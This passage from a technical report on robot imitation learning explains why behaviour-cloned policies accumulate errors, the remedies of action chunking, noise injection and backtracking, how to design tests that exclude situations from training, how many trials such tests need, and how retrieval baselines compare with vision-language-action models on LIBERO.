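| DAgger | Error rate $\epsilon$ on the policy's own states, and at most $u$ lost per wrong action | Extra cost of at most $uH\epsilon$ |
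| Cloning with log-loss, discrete actions | One learnable rule for all steps and a fixed maximum cost per episode | Can be none |
| Continuous actions, stable system | Smooth policy without memory, in the worst case | Error can grow at least as fast as $1.05^H$ |
| Continuous actions, unstable system | Any method that uses only the expert's recordings, in the worst case | Error can grow at least as fast as $2^H$ |
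| Continuous actions, well-spread data | Smooth policy and a stabilising expert | Error grows at most in proportion to $H$ |

In a simulation of their stable example, Simchowitz and colleagues found that as training continued, the cloned policy strayed further when it was run, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system damped the random disturbances while the learned policies amplified their own. Cowling found a less extreme mismatch between held-out error and performance with a real robot arm.

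### Looking less often, or recording recoveries

Making a policy react less often can stop it from amplifying its errors. In action chunking, the policy observes once, predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before observing again. MIA's plans of eight small movements are an example. Feedback from an imperfect policy can add a new error before the last one has faded, although engineers usually expect frequent feedback to make control more accurate. During a chunk, a stable system has time to damp the earlier error.

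Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. The policy's error in use is then at most a constant multiple of its error on the expert's states, however long the task. The proof also assumes that the policy would be stable in the physics it has implicitly learned, which need not be accurate. The chunks can be fairly short, since the required length grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the system's stability.

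The policy has to carry out the chunk, not just predict it. On a simulated tool-hanging task, Zhang and colleagues trained policies to predict action sequences of various lengths, then varied how many of the predicted actions the robot performed before taking a new observation. Performing a few more actions greatly increased success, while the length of the prediction mattered much less. The policies received the full state of the simulation, so chunking was not just making up for information missing from camera images.

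The tool-hanging robot is stable because the policy only chooses positions for its hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there. Many robot arms work this way. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task without such a controller, simple chunking performed very badly, because a runner that is losing its balance cannot safely go several time steps without reacting.

For unstable systems, the $2^H$ result rules out any fix that leaves the demonstrations unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed how they recorded them. In some episodes, they added random noise to the expert's actions as the system carried them out, but recorded the actions the expert intended. These recordings show how the expert corrects the deviations that the noise causes. In HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions instead gave very poor results, because the policy learned to copy the noise.

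This works because a policy's mistakes, like the noise, enter the system through its actions. The noise therefore produces the largest deviations, and the clearest examples of recovery, in the directions where the system amplifies mistakes most. Zhang and colleagues proved that with equal numbers of noisy and normal episodes, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. The normal episodes are needed because noise shifts the expert's average path, and a policy trained only on noisy episodes can keep some of that shift.

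In HalfCheetah, adding noise worked about as well as DAgger, even though the expert recorded all the data before the learned policy ever acted. This makes the method much more convenient, but the experts in these tests were trained networks, which can respond to any disturbance in a simulator. Jolting a robot arm while a person is controlling it to pour tea is less practical, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous tasks. Their proof also assumes that the system responds smoothly, which is doubtful when a gripper makes or breaks contact with an object.

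### Causal confusion

A policy can also fail because it has learned the wrong reason for the expert's action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on almost whenever the driver is braking, so a cloned policy can predict the driver's action well from the light alone, ignoring the road. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so a policy that relies on the light has no signal to start braking. It may therefore drive straight towards a pedestrian, even though the driver in the recordings was braking for pedestrians.

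Covering the dashboard would make the policy slightly worse at predicting recorded drives but better at driving. Testing on held-out demonstrations does not reveal the problem, because the human driver's braking turns on the dashboard light in those recordings too. More demonstrations of the same kind do not solve it either, since the light and the braking occur together in all of them. A robot policy that replays a memorised motion whenever it receives a familiar instruction relies on a convenient cue in a similar way.

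The agent's previous action is an especially common cue of this kind. People usually keep doing what they are already doing, so predicting that the last action will repeat is right at most steps and wrong at the few where something has to change. This may partly explain why Cowling's robot arm so often failed to start, since during the idle seconds in the recordings, a motionless arm reliably predicted that the arm would stay still. Zhang and colleagues note that action chunking can also prevent stalling in agents trained on demonstrations with pauses. This fits the explanation, because a long enough chunk extends past the pause.

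Telling a cause from a cue requires situations where one is present without the other. DAgger can produce them, for example when the policy approaches a pedestrian with the brake light off and the expert says to brake. De Haan and colleagues proposed a more targeted method. They trained a single network to act under many different assumptions about which inputs matter, then chose among the assumptions by asking an expert about selected states or by trying the resulting policies in the environment.

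### Do current policies recover from their own mistakes?

Current VLAs are trained mainly on successful demonstrations, with comparatively few examples of recovery. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) tested the consequences with three VLAs on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. The models were SmolVLA, π0.5 and π0-FAST, a related model that outputs actions as a sequence of discrete symbols.

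Landeg and Tambe doubled the time limit on the suite with the longest tasks, where the standard limit allows as few as fifteen steps more than the longest demonstration. This gave the policies more time to recover from errors, but success rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points. With the doubled limit, SmolVLA still failed in 39% of episodes, π0-FAST in 15% and π0.5 in 5%. The extra time rescued fewer than one in ten of SmolVLA's failures but roughly a third of π0.5's. Some of the rescued episodes may simply have been slow, and the policies may also have corrected small slips within the standard limit. But most of the episodes that failed at the standard limit were not ones the policies could fix by continuing.

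Landeg and Tambe then tested whether the same policies could succeed if something moved the arm back towards a familiar position. They trained a small network to estimate, from a policy's internal activations, whether the current episode would fail. When the estimate passed a threshold, a controller paused the policy, moved the arm back along its recent path and let the unchanged policy try again. The controller also reversed the gripper's commands, so moving back past a grasp reopened the gripper.

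| Policy | Success without backtracking | Success with backtracking | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

The policies had no extra training, and they had no extra steps because moving back counted towards the limit. In the rescued episodes they were evidently able to do the task, but not from the position they had reached. Covariate shift predicts this, although some of the benefit may come from having another attempt. The figure for π0.5 is also less certain than the others, because Landeg and Tambe chose the controller's settings using three of the five sets of trials, and in the other two π0.5 gained only 0.7 points.

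Backtracking helped less on the three suites of shorter tasks, where the policies rarely failed and an unnecessary interruption could spoil a successful attempt. On one of them, SmolVLA's success rate fell by 0.2 points. Even on the long tasks, backtracking eliminated less than half of each policy's failures. Retracing the arm's path does not put a displaced object back where it was, and may push it further away.

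## How can a test ensure that a situation was absent from training?

To test whether the kitchen robot can put away a blue mug without having seen one before, researchers need to be sure that its training data contained no blue mugs. If the robot fails, they also need to know whether the cause was the mug's novelty or something else, such as a slippery handle. DeepMind's orange-duck experiment dealt with both problems, and its design works for other tests.

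### Building the test

Researchers first have to name the factor that will differ between training and testing. Withholding blue mugs from training while keeping red mugs and blue bowls tests a new combination of colour and object, whereas withholding everything blue tests a new colour. *Generalization Through Hand-Eye Coordination* (2021) varied the position of objects on a table. A simulated robot arm learned from demonstrations in which the objects started in one region, and the researchers then tested it with objects inside and outside that region.

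Changing one factor at a time makes a failure easier to explain, but it can make a policy look more robust than it is. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark for VLAs, cites experiments in which a model handled each of several changes on its own but failed when they occurred together.

To ensure that a factor was absent from training, researchers need to remove every episode that contains it, even those that don't mention it. A blue mug at the back of the counter still shows the robot what blue mugs look like. The remaining data should otherwise stay as similar as possible to the original. If blue mugs were used only in the evening, removing those episodes also removes most of the evening scenes, and the robot may later fail because of the dim light rather than the unfamiliar mugs.

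A comparison robot, trained on an equal number of unrestricted episodes, shows how much difference the deletion made. Suppose the robot trained without blue mugs succeeds with 88% of red mugs and 60% of blue ones. It may generalise poorly, or blue mugs may be hard to see against the counter. If the comparison robot succeeds with 90% of red mugs and 85% of blue ones, the cost of withholding blue mugs is

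$$(85 - 60) - (90 - 88) = 23 \text{ percentage points}$$

The subtraction of 90 − 88 removes any general difference in skill between the two robots.

Finally, the robot has to act in a closed-loop test. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that learned to follow instructions in 3D video games mainly through behavioural cloning. Like the studies of Playroom agents and robot arms, the paper found that how well the agent predicted actions in held-out recordings was a poor guide to its performance, except for the most basic skills.

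They also warn that an agent can guess the task from the scene without using the instruction, for example when a carrot, a knife and a chopping board are in view. To check for this, they trained an agent that received no instructions. It performed very poorly, so most of their tasks did require language.

### Which inputs and actions change

In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025), Gao, Belkhale and colleagues introduced STAR-Gen, a more systematic way to name the factor. STAR-Gen classifies changes to a base task, such as "put carrot on plate". A change is visual if it alters the starting images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A change can have more than one of these labels, so there are seven possible combinations. Within these, STAR-Gen distinguishes 22 narrower types of change, called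 axes.

| Type of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Visual | The sink is a different colour |
| Semantic | "Put the orange object on the plate" |
| Behavioural | The carrot looks the same but is heavier |
| Visual and behavioural | The carrot starts somewhere else |
| Semantic and behavioural | "Put carrot in sink" |
| Visual and semantic | The carrot is purple, and the instruction names its colour |
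| All three | A courgette replaces the carrot |

The behavioural label, which records whether a change alters the correct action, matters most for interpreting a pass. A policy can pass a test with a nuisance change, such as a new sink colour, by ignoring the change, because the required action stays the same. If the change is counterfactual, such as a new destination for the carrot, a policy that ignores it fails because a different action is now correct.

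Gao and colleagues tried the system on a real robot arm with three VLAs: OpenVLA, MiniVLA and a reimplementation of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They trained each on Bridge V2, a public set of robot demonstrations, together with 10 or 50 new demonstrations of each of four base tasks. They tested each model five times on every base task and on each of 55 changes to those tasks, for a total of 885 trials.

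The models performed poorly on most axes. They generally handled purely visual changes better than changes that required different behaviour, although new camera angles were difficult. They were weak on semantic changes, even though each contained a pretrained language model. Models that did well on one visual axis tended to do well on the others (an average correlation of 0.84), but the semantic axes showed no similar correlation (−0.07). A policy that handles reworded instructions may therefore still fail to identify an object by its colour. These correlations come from only a few models, so their exact values are uncertain.

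Training OpenVLA on a larger and more varied robot dataset raised its average success on visual-and-behavioural changes from 22% to 48%, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028). However, Gao and colleagues made several such comparisons, which increases the chance that one of them looks significant by luck. In a separate comparison, a larger language model raised success on semantic changes from 18% to 35%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

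The second case study used a two-armed robot, thousands of hours of private demonstrations and longer tasks such as folding a dress. It covered 17 base tasks and 68 changes in 390 trials, an average of about 1.5 trials per condition for each of three models. Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device made the most progress. It handled instructions translated into a new language, where the other two models failed almost completely.

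The translation result also shows a limit of STAR-Gen, which describes how a test differs from the base task, not from all of the model's training data. The robot demonstrations may not have included the language, but the pretrained model behind the policy had probably been trained on it. Similarly, some of the 55 changes in the first study may have had close matches elsewhere in Bridge V2. Gao and colleagues chose the base task as their reference partly because it is hard to define what is new relative to a large dataset.

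### Mazes that never repeat

A situation's absence from training is much easier to verify when a program generates every situation. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, NeurIPS, 2025) introduces Labyrinth, a set of mazes designed for this purpose. The agent receives an image of the whole maze and moves one tile at a time towards a goal. The software computes a code from each maze's layout and rejects any layout it has already used, so no maze appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

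In the main experiment, each set had 100 mazes of 5 by 5 tiles. The agent always started in the lower left corner, with the goal in the upper right, and the demonstrations followed the shortest path.

| Training method | Training mazes solved | Validation mazes solved | Test mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 37% | 6% | 2% |
| DAgger | 57% | 5% | 4% |
| Behavioural cloning, ten times as much training | 100% | 41% | 34% |
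| Behavioural cloning, stronger image network | 100% | 56% | 53% |

Gavenski and Rodrigues let DAgger collect expert corrections only in the training mazes. This probably explains why DAgger did better than cloning in those mazes but had no clear advantage in new ones, since corrections collected with one arrangement of walls may not help with another.

The 2% result is a poor measure of how well cloning generalises, because that policy had not learned most of its training mazes. With the same demonstrations but more training or a stronger image network, cloning solved every training maze and far more of the test mazes. A policy can therefore fail a test because its network is weak or because it was trained too little.

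The better policies still performed much better on old mazes than on new ones. Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that these policies had not learned to navigate, because a policy that had would solve new mazes too. They also took a new image and searched for the training images that a cloned network represented most similarly. The agent was often in a different position in these images, but the walls around it were similar. This suggests that the policies relied on local wall patterns, which would be enough to solve some new mazes but not all.

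Even in Labyrinth, a test maze with a new layout can have the same solution as a training maze. Only 70 routes lead from one corner of a 5 by 5 grid to the opposite corner using just "up" and "right", so with 100 training mazes, some test mazes may repeat an entire training route. Gavenski and Rodrigues acknowledge that this can happen in small mazes. A stricter test would also exclude test mazes whose routes appeared in training, or use larger mazes and vary the start and goal.

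### Making a known task harder

Many robot tests change the lighting, add clutter or swap objects. In *Inductive Generalization for Robotic Manipulation*, Macaluso, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that policies can pass such tests by interpolating within familiar distributions. They instead make a task progressively harder along a chosen axis, an idea taken from tests of language models on sequence length and counting. Existing policies, including state-of-the-art vision-language-action models (VLAs), failed these tests, even when they had seemed to generalise to changes such as distracting objects.

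In the kitchen, the demonstrations might show the robot shelving one, two or three mugs, and the test would use four, five and so on. It is relatively easy to check that the harder versions were absent from training because each is defined by the number of mugs. The results can also show at what number the policy starts to fail, which a single hard test cannot.

Even a policy that generalises perfectly should succeed less often on longer tasks, because they offer more chances to fail. If the robot shelves each mug with 95% reliability, it shelves three mugs in 0.95³, or 86%, of attempts and five in 77%. A fall from 86% to 77% is therefore consistent with perfect generalisation, but a fall to zero would suggest that the robot had learned to shelve up to three mugs rather than a step it can repeat.

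Some tests of this kind stay within the training range. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (2026) defines a numbered family of tasks that share a template and differ only in details such as the location of the goal. Training always includes the first and last tasks, so every unseen task lies between two seen ones.

Policies can fail even on cases that fall between those they were trained on. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, includes demonstrations of shaking a pepper pot once or three times, then tests policies on shaking it twice. The policies failed to track the number of shakes, kept shaking and did not put the pot down. They did better when the test changed an object's colour or shape.

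Macaluso and colleagues argue that larger datasets and models do not address the problem their tests reveal. The failure of current models is consistent with this argument, but it cannot show how larger versions would perform.

### How familiar material gets into a test

A test case can be absent from the training data while a nearly identical one is present. Gavenski and Rodrigues showed this in MountainCar, a common benchmark in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Each episode starts from a slightly different position, so the exact test episode is usually new. Yet replaying one recorded sequence of actions in 100 new episodes gave an average score of −104.9, better than the −110 needed to solve the task. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they looked up the most similar recorded state at each step and copied the expert's action. This scored 3,530, against 3,536 for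 the expert. New starting positions therefore do little to test generalisation in either environment.

Training and testing can also share larger parts of a scene. For their main test of generalisation, Abi Raad and colleagues trained separate versions of SIMA, each with one environment left out. The version trained without WorldLab did especially well there. WorldLab is a research environment built on the same software engine as others that remained in the training data. Its tasks also relied more on general skills, such as recognising colours, so much of what the agent needed was already familiar.

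A test situation can also enter training through pretraining. SIMA used two pretrained networks, called encoders, to turn each image into numbers that the rest of the agent could use. Abi Raad and colleagues had fine-tuned these encoders on data from some of the games, and they reused them in the agents meant to be new to a game. Some of these agents had therefore never learned to act in the test game, but their encoders had already adapted to its visuals. Success there shows that an agent can act in a game without demonstrations from it, though the agent may still need earlier exposure to the game's visuals.

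Abi Raad and colleagues treat Goat Simulator 3 as the unconfounded case because the encoders had not been fine-tuned on it. An agent without any training on the game performed about as well as one trained only on it. This is evidence that visual fine-tuning was not the whole explanation. However, the researchers had relatively little data from the game, which probably made the specialised agent easier to match. The encoders' original training on internet images and video could also have included footage of the game.

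This problem is greater for SIMA's successor, which is built on Google's Gemini model. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) tested it on two games that they kept out of both its demonstrations and its later reinforcement learning. One was Minecraft, which they chose partly because the internet is full of material about it, so the test shows how well the agent can use knowledge already in Gemini. The other was ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, which they describe as entirely new to Gemini.

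A recently released game is less likely to have appeared in Gemini's training data, but it may still have done so, depending on when the data ended and what they included. ASKA also resembles one of the training games, Valheim, a survival game inspired by Norse mythology. Both involve gathering resources, crafting tools and fighting, so an agent can succeed in ASKA partly because it has practised similar tasks, even if it has never encountered ASKA.

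### Holding out a map, a mode or a whole game

What a successful test shows depends on how much of the game was new to the agent. In *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish between new maps, new modes and new games. The SIMA Team describe a narrower case, in which the agent starts from a saved point absent from the training data.

| What is held out | What usually stays familiar | What success can show |
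|---|---|---|
| A saved starting point | Maps, menus, items and rules | The agent copes with new arrangements in a familiar world |
| A map | Controls and rules | It can find its way through a new layout |
| A mode | Much of the game's appearance and many of its controls | It can cope with the particular rules, rewards or opponents that changed |
| A whole game | Common skills, such as navigating and using objects | It can transfer those skills to a new setting |

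Luo and colleagues cite experiments with Atari games in which policies failed when only the game's mode changed. A new game, by contrast, may require few new skills, so success in it does not show that an agent can work out unfamiliar rules.

Scoring each type of task separately helps to distinguish these possibilities. In Abi Raad and colleagues' experiment, agents that had not been trained on a game could often follow general instructions such as "go down the hill", but fell short on skills specific to that game. Agents trained only on that game showed the opposite pattern. An average over all the tasks would have hidden this difference.

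### Four ways to keep a case out

Deleting every example of a situation from the training data gives the strongest evidence that it was absent, provided researchers control all of the data. But they need reliable labels to find every example, and they also have to train a comparison agent. If a policy is built on a large pretrained model, they can usually delete examples only from the robot demonstrations. Removing blue mugs from the demonstrations, for instance, leaves any blue mugs in the pretraining data.

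Using separate sets of objects for training and testing takes less work because researchers don't have to delete any data. MESA does this in its suite with new kinds of object. The approach works well if the two sets differ enough, but a new mug may be almost identical to one used in training. The test objects may also be harder to handle for reasons unrelated to novelty, so researchers still need a comparison agent trained on them.

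Private test sets protect against a different problem, developers tuning their systems to the test. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without written instructions, has both public and semi-private games. Luo and colleagues describe a system built on Claude Opus 5 that reached the maximum score on all 25 public games, after its developer had worked with those games. In the standard set-up, the same model scored 30% on the semi-private games. The set-ups also differed in other ways, so this gap does not measure the effect of tuning alone. The developer also reported that a source-code leak had produced an invalid perfect run.

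For robots, an outside organisation can run the trials. *RoboDojo* (2026) lets researchers submit policies for remote testing on shared physical set-ups. Sharing set-ups makes the conditions more consistent, but the test is private only if developers cannot practise on the same configurations beforehand. Keeping a test secret also does not prevent pretraining on similar objects or games.

The remaining option is to search the training data after the test. A search is sometimes the only practical choice for a large existing dataset, such as the one used to train the robot model π0.7, where it is hard to tell seen tasks from unseen ones. A text search for "blue mug" will miss a blue mug that nobody described, and the results of a search for similar images depend on how the researchers define similarity. Finding a close match shows that the test was easier than it seemed, but finding none is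 weaker evidence that the situation was absent. Outside researchers usually cannot search the pretraining data of commercial models.

### How many trials are enough?

Even a perfectly withheld case can give a misleading result if there are too few trials. One way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, a range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If a policy succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent trials, the interval is

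$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Result | Observed success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 8 in 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 40 in 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |

*VLA-REPLICA* and the first STAR-Gen study used five trials per condition, so the result for any single condition is only a rough estimate. Averages over many conditions are more precise.

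Detecting a small difference in success rate between familiar and unfamiliar cases takes even more trials. Suppose the robot's true success rate is 80% with red mugs and 70% with blue ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 290 trials with each colour. With ten trials each, the absence of a significant drop is very weak evidence that the robot generalises.

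Sometimes the practical question is whether a policy is good enough to use. For this, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy*, calculate a lower bound on its success rate. The standard version of this bound, after $k$ successes in $n$ trials, is the rate $p$ for which

$$\Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ successes in } n \text{ trials}) = 0.05$$

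If the true rate were below $p$, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The paper's version adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which gives a slightly tighter bound.

In one test, a robot had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table during training. With objects that were not red added to the table, it succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, which gave a lower bound of 64% on its success rate. With another red object added, it succeeded in only 4 of 50, which gave a lower bound of 3.5%. A user who needed a 60% success rate could accept the robot in the first setting but not in the second.

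The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Vincent and colleagues therefore recommend choosing in advance the number of trials and the rule for setting up each one. Stopping after a run of successes or testing while the light changes at sunset would invalidate the bound.

The bound also applies only to the conditions that the researchers sampled. The 64% figure describes that robot with that selection of objects in that room, and the mathematics does not extend it to another kitchen. It is also hard to guess which changes will matter. When Vincent and colleagues changed the colours in five simulated tasks, the policies did much worse on two and about the same on the other three, with no obvious reason for the difference.

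For the same reason, repeating a trial with one new object is not equivalent to testing more objects. Suppose researchers test ten unfamiliar objects five times each. If the results for the same object have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 trials provide about as much information about unfamiliar objects in general as 17 independent trials would:

$$\frac{50}{1 + (5 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 17$$

Fifty trials with a single blue mug could measure the robot's success rate with that mug precisely, but would show little about how it handles other unfamiliar combinations.

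Two networks trained on the same demonstrations can behave differently, so results can also vary between training runs. Abi Raad and colleagues trained their main agent three times, but trained each agent with a held-out game only once. More trials with one of those agents would measure its success rate more precisely, but wouldn't show how much that rate would change if they trained the agent again.

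## How much success could come from replaying demonstrations?

A policy can succeed in a new situation by repeating what an expert did in a similar one. Gavenski and Rodrigues showed this for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, where a policy that copied the action from the most similar recorded moment scored almost as well as the expert. On one of the most widely used benchmarks for robots that pick up and place objects, a policy that only looks up recorded actions and averages them succeeds in more than nine out of ten attempts. These tasks seem harder to do this way than Hopper, because the robot has to find things in camera images and follow an instruction.

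### LIBERO and its harder versions

The benchmark is LIBERO, on which Landeg and Tambe tested backtracking. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns one task after another and carries knowledge between them. It has 130 tasks for a simulated arm, each with a written instruction and 50 demonstrations. Researchers now mostly use it to compare VLAs, which they train on 40 tasks and test on the same 40. These tasks form four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In the Object suite, for example, the robot puts a named grocery item in a basket.

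Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by slight changes in the objects' starting positions. The instruction, background, objects and condition for success all stay the same. Several VLAs score above 95% on this test, but it covers only the lowest level of novelty, a new arrangement of the same objects.

Two groups released harder versions of LIBERO in October 2025. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made LIBERO-Plus by varying the camera angle, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise and the layout of the objects. The success rate of π0 fell from 94% to 16% with new camera angles and to 7% with new starting poses. Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% across all seven types of change and 96.2% with new starting poses,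 although new viewpoints and large rearrangements remain difficult.

LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues also tried more extreme changes. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the policy still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also carried out the usual task when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

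Some of the original LIBERO-PRO scores are unreliable, however. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that the released code gave policies the original instruction even when it was supposed to test a reworded instruction or a different task. A policy could therefore fail the different task by following the instruction it was given, or seem to cope with rewordings it had never received. With the right instructions, π0.5 still succeeded in only 11 to 53% of trials with a different task, depending on the suite. The tasks were feasible, since a scripted program given every object's position succeeded in 90 of 100 trials on the Object suite, where π0.5 scored 11%.

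### Acting by lookup

A retrieval policy finds the recorded moments most similar to the present one and reuses the actions that followed them. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built one for LIBERO from 1,693 demonstrations. The "kNN" in the title stands for "k nearest neighbours", the standard name for this kind of lookup. Their policy works as follows:

1. Before the test, it stores every second frame of the demonstrations, about 137,000 in all, each with the sequence of actions that came next.
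2. During the test, it converts the current camera images and the instruction into lists of numbers, using networks that other researchers had already trained on photographs and captions.
3. It computes the distance $d_i$ between the current moment and each stored moment $i$. The distance combines differences in the images, the instruction, the arm's pose, the time since the start and the last few observations.
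4. It selects the $k$ closest moments, with at most one from each demonstration, and averages their action sequences.

The average gives closer moments more weight:

$$\hat a = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i a_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-d_j/\tau}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the recorded action sequence, and a smaller $\tau$ gives the closest matches more influence. Suppose $\tau$ is 1, the three nearest moments are at distances 1, 2 and 3, and after those moments the expert moved the gripper 10, 14 and 20 mm to the right. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the robot moves the gripper about 12 mm to the right.

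Every action the policy takes is a weighted average of recorded actions, so it lies inside their convex hull. The episode as a whole can still be new, because the policy searches the demonstrations again as it goes and can draw on different ones each time. This lets it react to what happens, unlike a robot that plays back one recording from start to finish.

This policy succeeded in 91.7% of 2,000 LIBERO episodes, compared with 97.7% for π0.5. Grachev and colleagues tuned settings such as $k$ on ten of the 50 starting arrangements for each task, but the success rate on the other 40 was almost the same, at 91.6%.

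Grachev and colleagues also tested retrieval on 420 LIBERO-Plus variants, where it succeeded in 82.4% and π0.5 in 85.5%. The difference is 13 episodes, and the 95% Wilson intervals overlap (78 to 86% for retrieval and 82 to 89% for π0.5), so this test does not clearly show which is better. Retrieval also outperformed seven of the nine VLAs in the comparison, partly because the public versions of some models were weak. For example, the π0 that Grachev and colleagues downloaded scored 72% on ordinary LIBERO, far below the 94% that Fei and colleagues measured.

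Removing parts of the retrieval policy shows what it depends on:

| Version of the retrieval policy | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|
| Complete | 91.7% |
| Only the single nearest moment | 78.6% |
| Only 10% of the demonstrations | 77.4% |
| No instruction | 64.6% |
| Raw pixels instead of a pretrained image network | 57.2% |

Ten per cent of the demonstrations is about four per task. A policy can solve over three quarters of the episodes by averaging actions from these few recordings, so those episodes require little generalisation.

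Removing the instruction left success at 99.6% on the Object suite but reduced it to 8.8% on Goal. All ten Goal tasks start from the same scene, so without an instruction the policy can do little better than pick one at random. In the Object suite, the arrangement of the groceries is enough to identify the task.

This helps to explain why Fei and colleagues found that one VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the real one. When they asked VLAs for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. Doing well on reworded instructions is therefore weak evidence that a policy understands language, because rewording wouldn't affect a policy that ignores language either.

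### Do the learned policies work by lookup?

Retrieval reaches 91.7% on LIBERO, so a similar score does not show that a VLA can do anything retrieval cannot. But the VLA may not work by retrieval, because a policy that locates objects and plans its movements could solve the same easy tasks. To find out how a policy works, researchers need to examine its actions or internal activity as well as its score.

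He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, found strong signs of lookup in a smaller type of policy. Diffusion Policy starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of actions. They trained it on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place, and left a square in the middle of the workspace empty. They then measured how closely its movements $\tau$ matched the nearest recorded movement $\tau_1$, relative to the gap between $\tau_1$ and the next nearest, $\tau_2$:

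$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{distance}(\tau, \tau_1)}{\text{distance}(\tau_1, \tau_2)}$$

An exact copy scores 1, and a movement halfway between the two recordings scores 0.5. When the cup was between training positions, the policy produced a near copy of one of the neighbouring movements instead of blending them. Its output closely matched a recorded movement even when the experimenters replaced the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog.

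He and colleagues then built a lookup table with a small image network. With the cup at its training positions, the table and Diffusion Policy both succeeded every time, but the table chose its actions in about 0.009 seconds, compared with 2.65 for Diffusion Policy. Most of their comparisons kept the cup at a training position and changed other things, such as the lighting or the objects around it, so the equal scores are weak evidence of how either method handles new cup positions. The evidence that Diffusion Policy copies its demonstrations comes from the shape of its movements.

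The result also does not extend to every imitation-trained policy. A later version of the work, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, compares three policies trained on the same data. Diffusion Policy memorised movements. ACT, a network that predicts chunks of actions, interpolated between movements but performed poorly on unfamiliar images. GR00T, an extensively pretrained VLA from Nvidia, interpolated and also handled unfamiliar images. In slides on the study, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe GR00T's behaviour outside the training distribution as a mixture of interpolation and memorisation.

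Grachev and colleagues compared the actions of larger VLAs during LIBERO episodes with those that retrieval would have produced at the same moments. They measured agreement with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if retrieval predicts no better than a constant average. The values for eight VLAs ranged from 0.63 to 0.93. The demonstrators' own actions, in recordings left out of the memory, scored 0.78, so five of the eight VLAs stayed closer to the retrieved average than the demonstrators did.

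This shows that the VLAs rarely do anything unusual on LIBERO, but it doesn't show that they look actions up. Two people reach for the same bowl slightly differently, and a network trained on both tends to smooth out the difference, as does averaging retrieved actions. A policy that had learned a general rule for reaching could therefore agree with retrieval more closely than an individual demonstrator does.

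A more direct test is to run retrieval on a VLA's own internal features. A typical VLA uses a large image-and-text network to process the camera images and the instruction, and a smaller action network to turn the result into movements. Grachev and colleagues kept the image-and-text network and replaced the action network with a lookup. If the action network only used these features to retrieve similar moments in the demonstrations, the lookup should perform about as well.

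| Model | LIBERO, full VLA | LIBERO, retrieval on its features | LIBERO-Plus, full VLA | LIBERO-Plus, retrieval on its features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 81.8% | 85.5% | 65.7% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 91.4% | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 83.0% | 74.0% | 65.7% |
| Evo-1 | 95.4% | 87.1% | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.9% | 87.6% | 80.2% | 66.4% |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 88.6% | 64.5% | 78.1% |
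| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 95.0% | 25.7% | 74.0% |
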